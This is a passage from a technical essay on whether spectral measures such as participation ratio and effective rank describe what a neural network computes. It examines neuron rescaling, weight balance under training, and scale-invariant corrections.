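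They offer some evidence that the compressed layers are useful. Simple classifiers trained on each layer did best between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the models. Text embeddings from these layers also scored 10 to 20 percent higher on 32 tasks than those from early or late layers. Next-token prediction, however, kept improving up to the last layer. The massive activations appear within the first 1,000 or so training steps in Pythia models and persist to the end. They even occur in OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models, whose attention heads have a built-in way to attend to nothing and so shouldn't need to use the first token for that.

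This evidence makes it likely that massive activations have some effect, but it is much weaker evidence that a low effective rank does. The compressed layers and the best layers for classification are at similar depths, but many other things also happen in the middle of a network. A classifier that reads the other tokens' vectors isn't reading a one-dimensional cloud, because the length of the first token's vector doesn't affect the spectrum of the rest. Comparing classification scores with and without the ablation would be a better test.

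A more basic objection is that later blocks don't read the raw vectors. As *further comments* stresses, GPT-2-style models normalize the residual stream every time a block reads from it. In the example with 100 ordinary tokens, suppose all the vectors are perpendicular and the first has length 100. Without centering, the participation ratio of the raw vectors is 1.02. After RMSNorm with equal gains, all 101 vectors have the same length and the participation ratio is 101. Similarly, in the Pythia-160M measurements described earlier, no single component dominates after the final normalization.

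This objection does not apply to OLMo 2, which normalizes the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks instead of their inputs, so the raw spectrum does describe the blocks' input. OLMo 2 is also one of the models whose component counts above do not collapse.

The raw length also matters in models that normalize each block's input, because each block adds its output to the unnormalized vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns an ordinary token of length 1 by 45 degrees, but turns a first token of length 1,000 by less than a tenth of a degree. The first token's normalized input is therefore almost the same in every block until its length comes back down, and an attention head needs this stability to use the token as a fixed place to put its attention. The length affects how one token changes from layer to layer, but an effective rank computed over the whole prompt falls as if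 all the tokens had lost dimensions.

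## Whether the scale chosen by training carries meaning

The effects of rescaling suggest a general argument against treating a spectrum measure as a fact about what a network computes:

1. Where the architecture allows it, rescaling a layer's neurons gives a network that computes the same function.
2. A property of what a network computes must be the same for any two networks that compute the same function.
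3. Effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank can differ between a network and its rescaled copy.

So these measures are not properties of what the network computes.

The first and third premises follow from algebra, so only the second is open to dispute. Taken literally, it also rules out exact rank, because adding a neuron with no outgoing weights can raise the rank without changing the network's outputs. A defender of the measures can reply that a hidden representation describes how a network reaches its outputs, and that two networks can reach the same outputs in different ways. This reply doesn't cover rescaling, since every neuron still responds to the same inputs and adds the same amount to the next layer. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim compares the similar rescaling of attention heads to a change in the units of measurement. The argument therefore still holds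 if the second premise is limited to networks that differ only in the units of their neurons.

Kim makes the same argument about the gradient scores engineers use to decide which attention heads to remove. He proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, and concludes that the scores are "not properties of the learned function at all". In his most extreme case, a text classifier and its rescaled copy made identical predictions, but after he removed the 22 lowest-scoring heads from each, one had an accuracy of 94.84 percent and the other 50.92 percent. Rescaling doesn't change gradients with respect to the input, because they depend only on the function.

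The argument covers every possible network, including rescaled copies that no one would train. If training always produced the same scales for the same function, the third premise would be false for the networks that researchers measure.

### What training does to a neuron's scale

Let $w$ hold a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, and $v$ its outgoing weights. The training loss $L$ depends only on the network's outputs, so for every $a>0$

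$$L(aw,\;v/a)=L(w,v).$$

The right side doesn't depend on $a$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $a$ is zero. At $a=1$ this gives

$$w\cdot\nabla_wL-v\cdot\nabla_vL=0.$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that $dw/dt=-\nabla_wL$ and $dv/dt=-\nabla_vL$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\big)=-2\,(w\cdot\nabla_wL-v\cdot\nabla_vL)=0.$$

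Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that under gradient flow, the difference between the squared norms of the incoming and outgoing weights stays constant for every hidden neuron of a fully connected ReLU network. They also proved a version for whole layers of convolutional networks.

Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so the two norms become nearly equal if the weights start small and grow. For example, squared norms of 2 and 1 might grow to 101 and 100. If the norms are equal at the start, they stay equal, as *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) notes for networks with one hidden layer. A large initial difference also persists throughout training, such as one created by multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10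 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 before training.

Weight decay removes the difference. It adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2)$ to the loss, which adds $-\beta w$ and $-\beta v$ to the two rates of change. The difference $\delta=\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2$ then satisfies $d\delta/dt=-2\beta\delta$, so it shrinks exponentially:

$$\delta(t)=\delta(0)\,e^{-2\beta t}.$$

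Rescaled copies of a network make the same predictions, so their training losses differ only in the weight decay penalty, which is proportional to $a^2\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2/a^2$. Weight decay therefore favors the scale that minimizes this penalty, $a^2=\lVert v\rVert/\lVert w\rVert$, where both norms equal $\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert\lVert v\rVert}$. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) gives the same condition.

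In the two-neuron network from the start, the first neuron has an incoming norm of $\sqrt3$ (counting its bias) and an outgoing norm of 2, and the second has norms of $\sqrt2$ and 1. Balancing multiplies their activations by 1.07 and 0.84, and the participation ratio becomes 1.43. Balancing the copy with the first neuron multiplied by 10 also changes its participation ratio to 1.43, from 1.01.

### Balanced weights do not give equal variances

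Balancing determines each neuron's variance, but it doesn't make the variances equal. Let $q=\lVert w\rVert\lVert v\rVert$, which rescaling doesn't change, and let $s$ be the direction of $w$. If $x$ includes a constant 1 for the bias, a balanced neuron's activation is $\sqrt q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s\cdot x)$, and its variance is

$$q\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(s\cdot x)\big).$$

The factor $q$ reflects how strongly the neuron affects the next layer. If two uncorrelated neurons have equal input variances but $q$ values of 1 and 16, their participation ratio is 1.12. This low value is arguably meaningful, since one neuron affects the output much more than the other.

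The other factor depends on the units of the inputs, so weight decay replaces an arbitrary neuron scale with one that depends on those units. Suppose two neurons without biases read independent lengths in meters, and have equal variances and balanced weights. Recording one length in centimeters makes that input 100 times larger. The neuron that reads it then needs a $q$ only a hundredth as large to compute the same function, so its balanced incoming weight shrinks to a tenth. Its activation becomes 10 times larger, and the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.02.

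Real optimizers also don't follow gradient flow exactly. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the conservation proof no longer applies. Kim reports in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that weight decay does not restore the balance between paired matrices in transformers. In a 101-million-parameter model, the norms of the query and key matrices ended within a factor of about 1.2 of each other after normal training, but about a factor of 20 apart when he made them unequal before training. Query and key norms in the public model Pythia-410M also drifted apart during ordinary training, by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers. In the eight public checkpoints that Kim examined for the gradient study, rescaling by factors between 0.84 and 1.08 was enough to balance the paired weights. Ordinary training therefore often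 ends near balance, but not always, so each model has to be checked.

Because training favors certain scales, the participation ratio can support a claim about the trained parameters. If researchers train two networks with the same procedure on inputs in the same units, a difference in participation ratio is unlikely to come from arbitrary rescaling. But the ratio still isn't a property of the function alone, because a different penalty or different units would give a different ratio for the same function.

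### Training after a rescaling

Two networks that compute the same function can learn differently when trained further. Multiplying a weight matrix by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$, so each gradient descent step becomes $c^2$ times smaller relative to the matrix's size. If another matrix is divided by $c$ to keep the function the same, its relative steps become $c^2$ times larger.

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Tongxi Wang, 2026) shows that the initial scales of neurons can determine which of them learn a feature. Wang trained eight ReLU neurons to reproduce the output of a single target neuron. All eight started with the same direction and the same contribution to the output. When their scales were also the same, all eight learned the target's direction, and each ended up supplying an eighth of the output. In a second run, he gave one neuron a large outgoing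 weight and a small incoming one, and the other seven the reverse. The network started and ended with the same function as in the first run, but the one neuron learned the target and the contributions of the other seven went to zero.

With the scales Wang used, the favored neuron's direction initially turns about 65,000 times faster than the others'. That neuron removes nearly all the error before the others have time to turn, so little is left to turn them. Wang proves that this happens whenever the imbalance is large enough and the starting direction is within 60 degrees of the target. In another experiment, with two target neurons, he started eight neurons in different directions and changed only which two had large outgoing weights. Those two learned the targets in all 20 random trials for each of two assignments. But when both started closer to the same target, other neurons sometimes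 fit part of the second target.

Wang's formulas also give the final activations. The neuron that computes the whole function ends with an incoming norm of 0.18, while the seven that contribute nothing each have a norm of 5.7. The useful neuron therefore has about 0.014 percent of the layer's variance, and the first principal component describes almost only the idle neurons. Training produced these scales, but they are nearly the opposite of each neuron's importance, so variance is a misleading measure of importance here. The model was trained without weight decay, which would eventually shrink the idle neurons' weights.

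A good choice of scale can also speed up training. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, rescaled the neurons of ReLU networks once, before training. Fully connected networks classifying CIFAR-10 images then reached 99 percent training accuracy in as little as two thirds of the usual number of passes through the data. For a convolutional network, the best test accuracy rose from 77 to 80 percent. The benefit faded as the learning rate rose.

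Kim proves that no standard optimizer, including gradient descent, AdamW and Lion, keeps two rescaled copies of a language model equivalent if both use the same learning rate. Adam's normalization doesn't help, because it gives both copies steps of the same size. Staying equivalent would require larger steps for the enlarged matrix and smaller ones for its partner.

To measure the damage from rescaling, he trained a 124-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps, reset the optimizer, and continued for 5,000 steps from either the original weights or a copy rescaled by factors that grew with depth. Rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001 at the restart, but over seven random seeds the final perplexity averaged 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the original. Periodically rebalancing the matrices brought the perplexity back to 20.85. With Lion, which uses only the sign of each update,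 rescaling a 101-million-parameter model before training raised the final perplexity from 24.15 to 58.32.

These results show that scale affects learning, but they do little to support participation ratio as a measure of it. Kim multiplied each matrix by a single factor, which leaves every spectrum measure unchanged. The two copies therefore had the same participation ratio at every layer when training resumed, but one learned much worse. The learning experiments support a claim about the parameters together with an optimizer. Someone who wants to predict how a network will learn should compare the norms of its incoming and outgoing weights, which spectrum measures don't capture.

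### Probes, noise and rounding

An ordinary linear probe, a linear model trained on stored activations, can undo any rescaling by adjusting its weights. A ridge-regression probe can't do so freely, because its loss includes a penalty of $\tau$ times the sum of its squared weights.

Suppose a target equals $c$ times the activation along one principal component, whose variance over $N$ inputs is $\lambda$. A probe with weight $b$ on that component minimizes

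$$N\lambda\,(c-b)^2+\tau b^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=c\,\frac{N\lambda}{N\lambda+\tau}.$$

The components are uncorrelated, so the same formula applies to each separately. With 1,000 inputs and a penalty of 100, the probe recovers 91 percent of a signal along a direction with variance 1. If that direction is a single neuron, uncorrelated with the others, dividing its activation by 10 reduces the recovered share to 9 percent. Dividing by 100 reduces it to 0.1 percent at the same penalty, even though the neuron still carries the same information.

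Adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every activation also affects a linear probe, on average, like a ridge penalty of $Ns^2$. Rounding activations in steps of $\Delta$ acts roughly like adding noise of variance $\Delta^2/12$, as long as $\Delta$ is small compared with the activations. In all these cases, a neuron's scale determines how well its signal survives.

The participation ratio is still a poor guide to what such a probe can read. In the earlier layer of 1,000 uncorrelated neurons, with 10,000 inputs and a penalty of 100, multiplying one neuron by 2,000 lowers the participation ratio to almost exactly 1, and so does dividing the other 999 by 2,000. The probe still recovers 99 percent of a signal in any of those 999 neurons after the multiplication, but only 0.0025 percent after the division. This is because the penalty's effect depends on a direction's actual variance, while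 the participation ratio depends only on each direction's share of the total.

Each neuron's share of the total variance matters more when all the neurons have the same rounding step. With 8-bit numbers, the enlarged neuron's range would require a step of about 63. The other 999 neurons, whose values mostly lie between −3 and 3, would then all round to zero, so the low participation ratio would coincide with a loss of information.

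One can use this objection to defend a claim about how easily information can be read out, provided one states the penalty, noise level or precision. Whether effective rank is a useful summary of readability in practice is an empirical question.

### Whether effective rank predicts performance

Recent evidence is mixed. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) compared small language models pretrained at different learning rates. RankMe, the effective rank on uncentered singular values, correlated strongly with the models' scores on the MMLU knowledge test after a further stage of training. Their accuracy before that stage did not predict later results. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) combined five image encoders with six text encoders. Larger text encoders raised both RankMe and linear-probe performance, while the size of the image encoder had little effect on RankMe. Both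 comparisons varied only one or two training choices, so other effects of those choices could explain why RankMe and performance rose together.

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested a much more varied set of 260 vision models on six image-classification datasets. They scaled every feature vector to length 1, then trained a ridge probe with a small penalty of 0.001. As a check, they gave each test image the label of its nearest training image. The table shows the range of rank correlations with accuracy across the six datasets.

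| Measure | Ridge probe | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.09 to 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.56 |
| RankMe divided by layer width | −0.55 to 0.01 | −0.26 to 0.28 |
| Stable rank | −0.26 to 0.41 | 0.03 to 0.60 |
| Condition number | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.33 |
| TwoNN | −0.76 to −0.18 | −0.69 to −0.21 |

RankMe's modest correlation largely disappeared when RankMe was divided by the layer's width, so much of it may only reflect that wider models tend to be better. TwoNN was the most consistent predictor, but lower dimension went with higher accuracy, so "more dimensions are better" is not a safe rule even within one study. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, mostly lost its correlation under the nearest-neighbor test. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that its apparent success came from how they fitted the linear probe. The nearest-neighbor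 test also depends on neuron scale.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small language models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), varying model size, amount of data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final vector into scores for the next token. The best models often had a high effective rank, but models with nearly the same loss could differ in effective rank by a factor of two. Larger batches raised it without reliably improving performance, and weaker weight decay lowered it with inconsistent effects on performance. The effective rank of the final activations varied little and didn't explain the differences in performance.

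They also tested the idea that low effective rank causes small models to get worse late in training. Pythia-14M got worse as its effective rank dropped sharply, but a similar model they trained on less data with smaller batches did not, despite having a very low effective rank. Low rank did matter after quantization. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, had an extremely low effective rank and performed well at full precision, but degraded severely when quantized. This fits the expectation that an uneven spectrum causes more trouble when numbers are less precise, although the result concerns weights, not activations.

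Effective rank can rise as a model gets worse. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps, either on a normal set of instructions or on the same eight examples repeatedly. The repeated examples raised the loss on held-out text from 2.53 to 4.43, but they also raised RankMe and increased the effective rank on eigenvalues from 175 to 329. This held for all three random seeds. Anyone checking only for a falling rank would have judged this model, the most damaged one, to be the healthiest. An excessive learning rate also damaged the model, but in that case the centered version of RankMe fell and the effective rank on eigenvalues didn't clearly change.

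The result also depends on the layer. In the middle layer of the original model, massive activations kept the effective rank computed from eigenvalues at 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, so it could hardly go lower. Scaling each token's vector to the same length raised it to 309.

Wang then built an alarm that responded to changes in either direction. It detected all the damaged runs within 10 to 60 steps, and the direction of the change helped identify the type of damage. But it gave an earlier warning than the loss on held-out text in only one of nine tests, by 10 steps, and raised false alarms on healthy runs. A change in effective rank during a single training run can help diagnose a problem, but held-out loss is a simpler and more reliable way to detect one.

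## Measures that ignore neuron scale, and how to compare layers and models

An ideal measure of dimension would ignore every change that leaves the network's function alone and respond to all others. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) likewise say that a measure comparing two representations should ignore exactly the transformations under which the researcher counts representations as equivalent. Their survey lists six kinds of transformation that researchers usually consider. These include multiplying the whole representation by one constant, which is too narrow for a ReLU layer, and applying any invertible matrix, which is too broad. The list doesn't include the intermediate case of multiplying each neuron by its own positive factor.

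Several corrections do ignore per-neuron rescaling, but each gives up some other information.

### Standardization

The simplest correction subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Rescaling multiplies the centered activation and the standard deviation by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Every variance becomes 1, and the participation ratio of $d$ neurons becomes

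$$\frac{d^2}{\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}^2},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $r_{ii}=1$. Effective rank and TwoNN also ignore neuron scale if one computes them from standardized activations.

Standardization gives a neuron with very low variance as much weight as one with high variance. In a layer of 100 independent neurons, two with a standard deviation of 1 and 98 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the raw participation ratio is 2.02 and the standardized one is 100. If the 98 low-variance neurons carry only noise that doesn't affect later layers, the standardized value is badly misleading. But the raw value is misleading if those neurons are useful and were simply rescaled, with their activations divided by 100 and their outgoing weights multiplied by 100. The activations can be identical in both cases, so no measure computed from activations alone can tell them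 apart.

Excluding neurons whose standard deviation is below a threshold has the same problem as using a tolerance for numerical rank, because rescaling can move a neuron across the threshold. Dead neurons have a standard deviation of zero, so one has to leave them out and report how many there were.

Neurons that rarely activate cause a different problem. If a ReLU neuron is active on one input in 10,000, its standardized value on that input is about 100, however weakly it activates. In a layer of 1,000 standardized neurons, two inputs are typically about 45 apart, so this one neuron makes that input an outlier.

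Godfrey and colleagues compare ReLU networks using a variant that divides each neuron's column of activations by its Euclidean norm, which also cancels rescaling. Doing this before subtracting the mean gives little weight to a neuron that is always on and hardly varies, though nearly silent neurons still get full weight. For example, a neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 ends up with about 1 percent of the variance it would have with a mean of zero.

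### Whitening

Whitening also removes the correlations between neurons. It multiplies each activation vector by $C^{-1/2}$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix, which Cain describes as a choice of coordinates. Every direction then has variance 1, so effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank all equal the exact rank.

This makes the comparison useless, because measured activations nearly always have full rank. With 500 inputs, practically every layer of 1,000 neurons would get a value of 499, the maximum for 500 centered points.

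Whitening is more useful before a nearest-neighbor estimate, because it doesn't remove curvature. For example, it turns any ellipse into a circle, and TwoNN still gives about 1. Multiplying the representations by any invertible matrix then leaves the estimate unchanged, which suits attention values. But whitening also enlarges directions that contain only noise. A direction with a variance of one millionth grows by a factor of 1,000.

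It also requires many more inputs than neurons. Klabunde and colleagues report an objection by Kornblith and colleagues that if multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes a measure, and there are more neurons than inputs, the measure gives the same value for all full-rank representations. For example, 500 centered points that span 499 dimensions are all equally far apart after whitening. Each point's first and second neighbors are then at the same distance, so $\ln\mu$ is zero and TwoNN's estimated dimension is infinite.

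### Weighting neurons by their outgoing weights

To distinguish a useless quiet neuron from a useful one with a small scale, one has to look at the layers that follow. Suppose we replace neuron $j$'s activation $h_j$ with its mean $\bar h_j$. If $v_j$ holds its outgoing weights, the next layer's input changes by $(h_j-\bar h_j)v_j$. The average squared length of this change is

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_j)\,\lVert v_j\rVert^2.$$

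This is the pruning score that Asiaee found to be unaffected by rescaling. Multiplying each activation by $\lVert v_j\rVert$ before computing the covariance matrix turns it into a measure of dimension. In the example with 98 quiet neurons, the weighted participation ratio is 2.02 if all the outgoing weight vectors have the same length, and 100 if those of the quiet neurons are 100 times as long as the others.

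Asiaee also tested how much the weighting matters at the scales that training produces. He removed half of the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier, choosing them by variance alone or by the weighted score. He then swapped some of the remaining activations between images and checked how often the pruned network predicted the same class as the original network with the same swap. The two networks agreed 67.5 percent of the time with the weighted score and 66.6 percent with variance alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. After he rescaled the neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100, the gap grew to 13.1 percentage points. Variance alone was therefore adequate for choosing neurons in this network as trained, but that wasn't guaranteed.

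The weighting cancels rescaling in the measured layer but not in the next one. Suppose two independent neurons with equal variances each feed a different neuron in the next layer with a weight of 1, so the weighted participation ratio is 2. Multiplying one of those next-layer neurons by 10 raises its incoming weight to 10 and lowers the earlier layer's weighted participation ratio to 1.02, although nothing in the earlier layer has changed.

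This problem doesn't arise at two common sites. The last hidden layer of a classifier feeds the outputs, which have fixed scales. The MLP neurons of a Llama-style model write to the residual stream, where RMSNorm allows only sign flips, rescaling by a common factor and sometimes rotations. These operations leave the relative lengths of the outgoing weight vectors unchanged.

### Weighting neurons by the output gradient

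Output gradients cancel rescaling in both places. Let $y=F(h)$ be the part of the network that turns the measured layer's activations into outputs. If we multiply neuron $j$ by $c$ and compensate in the next weights, a given change in its activation has $1/c$ times its former effect on the output. The derivative $\partial y/\partial h_j$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $c$. If we rescale a later layer instead, $F$ remains the same function and the derivative doesn't change. The weight for neuron $j$ is

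$$g_j=\sqrt{\text{average over inputs of }\sum_k\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_j}\Big)^2}.$$

Multiplying each activation by $g_j$ before computing the spectrum removes the effect of rescaling any hidden layer.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, reach the same rule by treating the scale of an activation like a physical unit. A gradient has the inverse unit of its activation, so their product has no unit. They compare parts of a network during training by multiplying an activation's typical size by its gradient's typical size, because the gradient's size alone depends on the units.

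Gradient weighting depends on an arbitrary choice of which outputs to differentiate. In a language model, adding the same number to the scores of all possible next tokens leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that number varies with the input, the gradients of the scores can change. Differentiating log-probabilities instead avoids this problem. Computing the gradients of 100,000 log-probabilities separately would be slow, but one can give each log-probability a random sign, add them up and differentiate the sum. For each neuron, the square of that derivative equals, on average over the random signs, the sum of squares in the formula.

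Gradients also describe only the effects of tiny changes. A later ReLU neuron that is off passes no gradient back, even if a larger change in its input would switch it on. Weighting neurons by the size of their gradients or outgoing weights also ignores the direction of their effects. For example, the effects of two neurons with identical activations and opposite outgoing weights cancel exactly, yet both neurons can be weighted heavily.

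### The ceiling as a measure

The largest participation ratio that can be reached by rescaling a layer's neurons also doesn't depend on their original scale, because rescaling can produce the same set of participation ratios from any rescaled copy of the layer. This maximum depends only on the correlations between neurons, so the 98 quiet neurons again raise it to 100.

Exact duplicates don't affect the ceiling, which is its advantage over standardization. In the earlier example of a layer with 990 copies of one neuron and 10 independent neurons, the standardized participation ratio is 1.02, while the ceiling is 11, the number of distinct neurons. But a neuron with no outgoing weights can raise the ceiling, whereas both kinds of weighting give that neuron a weight of zero. The ceiling also describes a version of the layer that training may never produce, so it is best reported as an upper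 limit.

### Applying the measures to one network

In the earlier three-neuron layer, all variances are equal, neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and neuron 3 is uncorrelated with both. To compute the weighted measures, we add a second hidden layer with two neurons, A and B. Neurons 1 and 2 each feed A with a weight of 1, and neuron 3 feeds B with a weight of 2. The output is $A+0.2B$, and A and B are active on every input. The outgoing weight vectors of neurons 1, 2 and 3 have lengths 1, 1 and 2, and the gradients of the output with respect to these neurons are 1, 1 and 0.4.

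The table shows the effect of multiplying neuron 3 by 5, then also multiplying B by 10. The weights are changed each time to compensate, so the output is the same in all three columns.

| Measure of the first hidden layer | Original | Neuron 3 multiplied by 5 | B also multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw participation ratio | 1.95 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| After standardization | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
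| After whitening | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted by outgoing weights | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.01 |
| Weighted by output gradients | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Ceiling under rescaling | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The raw and standardized values agree in the first column only because the example started with equal variances. The gradient-weighted value is low because neuron 3 has little effect on the output and the other two neurons nearly duplicate each other. Measures that remove the effect of scale can therefore give different dimensions, and the right measure depends on whether the claim is about how neurons vary together or how much they affect the output.

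### Raw and standardized effective rank in real models

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues compared RankMe, a raw effective rank, with a standardized effective rank, layer by layer, in the September 2026 study described earlier. RankMe picked better layers on average, but the averages don't show how the two measures differ. The table shows how many percentage points the chosen layers scored below the best layers across the 21 combinations of model and task.

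| Layer chosen by | Median shortfall | Largest shortfall | Better, equal or worse than the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw effective rank (RankMe) | 0.81 | 5.58 | 8, 9, 4 |
| Standardized effective rank | 1.47 | 21.72 | 10, 3, 8 |
| Always the last layer | 0.90 | 16.94 | – |

Both measures tended to be higher in layers that performed better, and each was highest at the best-performing layer in three of the 21 cases. Both failed for Gemma 4 on UCF101, a collection of videos of human actions, where higher values went with worse performance. The best layers there were the 13th and 14th of 42.

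The standardized measure picked a layer that outperformed the last layer more often than RankMe did, but its worst pick reduced performance by almost four times as much as RankMe's.

This result is weak evidence against standardization in general, partly because the two measures also differ in centering and squaring. The study also used the residual stream, averaged over each input. The scales of residual-stream coordinates generally aren't arbitrary, so standardizing them discards differences that later blocks respond to. Finally, the clustering task depended on distances between raw vectors, which gives an unstandardized measure an advantage.

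Removing scale also didn't make nearest-neighbor estimates reliable. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues standardized every coordinate before estimating intrinsic dimension from 100 neighbors. For one model, the estimate's rank correlation with performance was 0.94 on one task and −0.66 on another.

Standardization did help Timkey and van Schijndel, who measured the similarity of word vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one coordinate averaged 180, while the rest averaged about −0.1. Similarities computed from the other 767 coordinates explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in the original similarities. Yet setting the large coordinate to zero hardly changed the model's predictions.

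Measured by raw similarities, information about word meaning seemed to decline in the last layers of several models. After standardization, the last layers matched human judgments of word similarity about as well as the middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant coordinates also had very large variances. So a large coordinate isn't necessarily important, even where the architecture fixes the coordinates' scales. Researchers should report both raw and standardized values in such cases.

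### What a comparison must hold fixed

Two measurements are comparable only if they come from the same kind of site. "MLP activations" could mean the input to the block, the neurons after the nonlinearity, or the block's output, and these allow different rescalings. Comparing models also requires treating normalization gains the same way in each, because folding a gain into the next weights changes the block's input.

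Centering can mean subtracting each neuron's mean over inputs or each input's mean over neurons. Chun and colleagues call the resulting quantities task dimensionality and neuron dimensionality, respectively. A paper that reports only "centered" activations leaves unclear which mean was subtracted. The residual stream of a model with LayerNorm needs both kinds of centering, because the mean of each vector does not affect later blocks.

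Researchers should compare layers and models on the same texts or images, and measure the first token separately. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in GPT-2's layers 2 to 11, the average cosine similarity between two first-position tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for other tokens. Including first tokens in only one model's sample can therefore by itself create a difference between the models' results. Comparing models that split text into tokens differently also requires a rule for matching the tokens, such as taking the last token of each word.

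The result also depends on whether one pools all the inputs or averages over groups. Schaeffer and colleagues compute three participation ratios: one computed within each group and then averaged, one computed from the group means, and one computed from the pooled data. The first two don't add up to the third. A measure averaged over single prompts therefore isn't comparable with one computed from a pool of prompts.

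Comparisons between layers or models should use the same number of inputs, because small samples bias the estimates downward, even after standardization. With 1,001 inputs, chance correlations reduce the standardized participation ratio of 1,000 independent neurons to about 500.

### Comparing layers of different widths

Many researchers divide by the layer's width, as Wang and colleagues do with effective rank. This puts all layers on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't make wide and narrow layers comparable in every respect. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the eigenvalues of MLP activations as a power law, with the $k$-th proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. In models such as Llama, $\alpha$ is about 1.1 to 1.3. With $\alpha=1.2$, widening a layer from 768 to 3,072 neurons raises the participation ratio from 13.2 to 15.2, but lowers it as a fraction of the width from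 1.7 to 0.5 percent. One could say that the wider layer uses more dimensions or that it wastes more of them, so papers should give both the participation ratio and the fraction.

When there are fewer inputs than neurons, the number of inputs limits the effective rank. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues therefore plot the standardized effective rank divided by the number of coordinates or by one less than the number of inputs, whichever is smaller.

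Width can also change within a model. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, trained language models whose middle layers are narrower than their early and late ones. They conclude that this design reduces representation collapse in those middle layers. With their default settings, the narrowest layer of the 2-billion-parameter model uses 480 coordinates, while every layer of the ordinary model uses 1,600. A participation ratio of 300 would be 63 percent of the narrowest layer's width but 19 percent of the ordinary model's.

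The choice of coordinates also matters. The coordinates that a narrow layer doesn't use skip it and return when the model widens again, so measuring every coordinate would mix the narrow layer's output with values left over from earlier layers. A claim that the narrow design prevents collapse therefore has to specify which coordinates were measured and how width was handled.

### Layers, checkpoints and separately trained models

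Two layers of one network have different neurons, so one can't match their scales neuron by neuron. If the claim is about how independently the neurons vary, standardizing both layers is enough, provided one has dealt with nearly silent neurons. One way to do this, which rescaling doesn't affect, is to leave out neurons whose gradient-weighted variance is a negligible share of the layer's total and standardize the rest.

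Two checkpoints from one training run are easier to compare because their neurons correspond. One can divide both checkpoints' activations by the standard deviations from the earlier one. Suppose two independent neurons start with equal variances, and the standard deviation of one later falls to a tenth of its initial value. With the earlier standard deviations, the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.02, while standardizing each checkpoint separately gives 2 both times and hides the change. But if that neuron's outgoing weights grew tenfold as its activation shrank, the fall to 1.02 would be misleading. Computing the gradient-weighted ratio at both checkpoints would distinguish these cases.

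Neurons in separately trained models do not match, and their scales generally differ too. Comparing raw values therefore requires the same input units, optimizer and weight decay, as well as several random seeds. Oskin's five converged runs with identical settings had participation ratios from 98 to 107, so a difference of five between two single runs would mean little.

### Reporting a range

Where neurons can be rescaled, reporting the lowest and highest possible values is more informative than reporting a single raw value. This range is more useful with a limit on how unequal the scaling factors can be, since without one, enlarging a single neuron can always bring the participation ratio close to 1.

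If the largest factor in the three-neuron layer is at most twice the smallest, the participation ratio can be anywhere from 1.37 to 2.10. It is lowest when neurons 1 and 2 are twice as large as neuron 3, because those two nearly duplicate each other. The lowest value always occurs with every factor at one of its limits, so with three neurons there are only eight combinations to check. With thousands of neurons there are too many to check, but one can search by switching one neuron at a time. Finding the highest value is still a convex problem.

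To see the effect of rescaling without assuming the worst case, one can draw a thousand sets of random lognormal factors, compute the participation ratio for each, and report the middle 95 percent of the values. This can be enough to show which of two layers has the higher participation ratio. In the earlier calculation for layers of 4,096 neurons, random factors cut the participation ratio of the layer with typical correlations of 0.01 by more than half, but it stayed far above that of the layer with correlations of 0.1.

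Any limit on the rescaling factors is a judgment, but the network's weights can inform it. For each ReLU neuron, one can compute the factor that would give its incoming and outgoing weight vectors equal length. If these factors are all close to 1, large rescalings are mostly hypothetical for that network. If they vary tenfold, the raw value depends heavily on scales that weight decay would eventually change.

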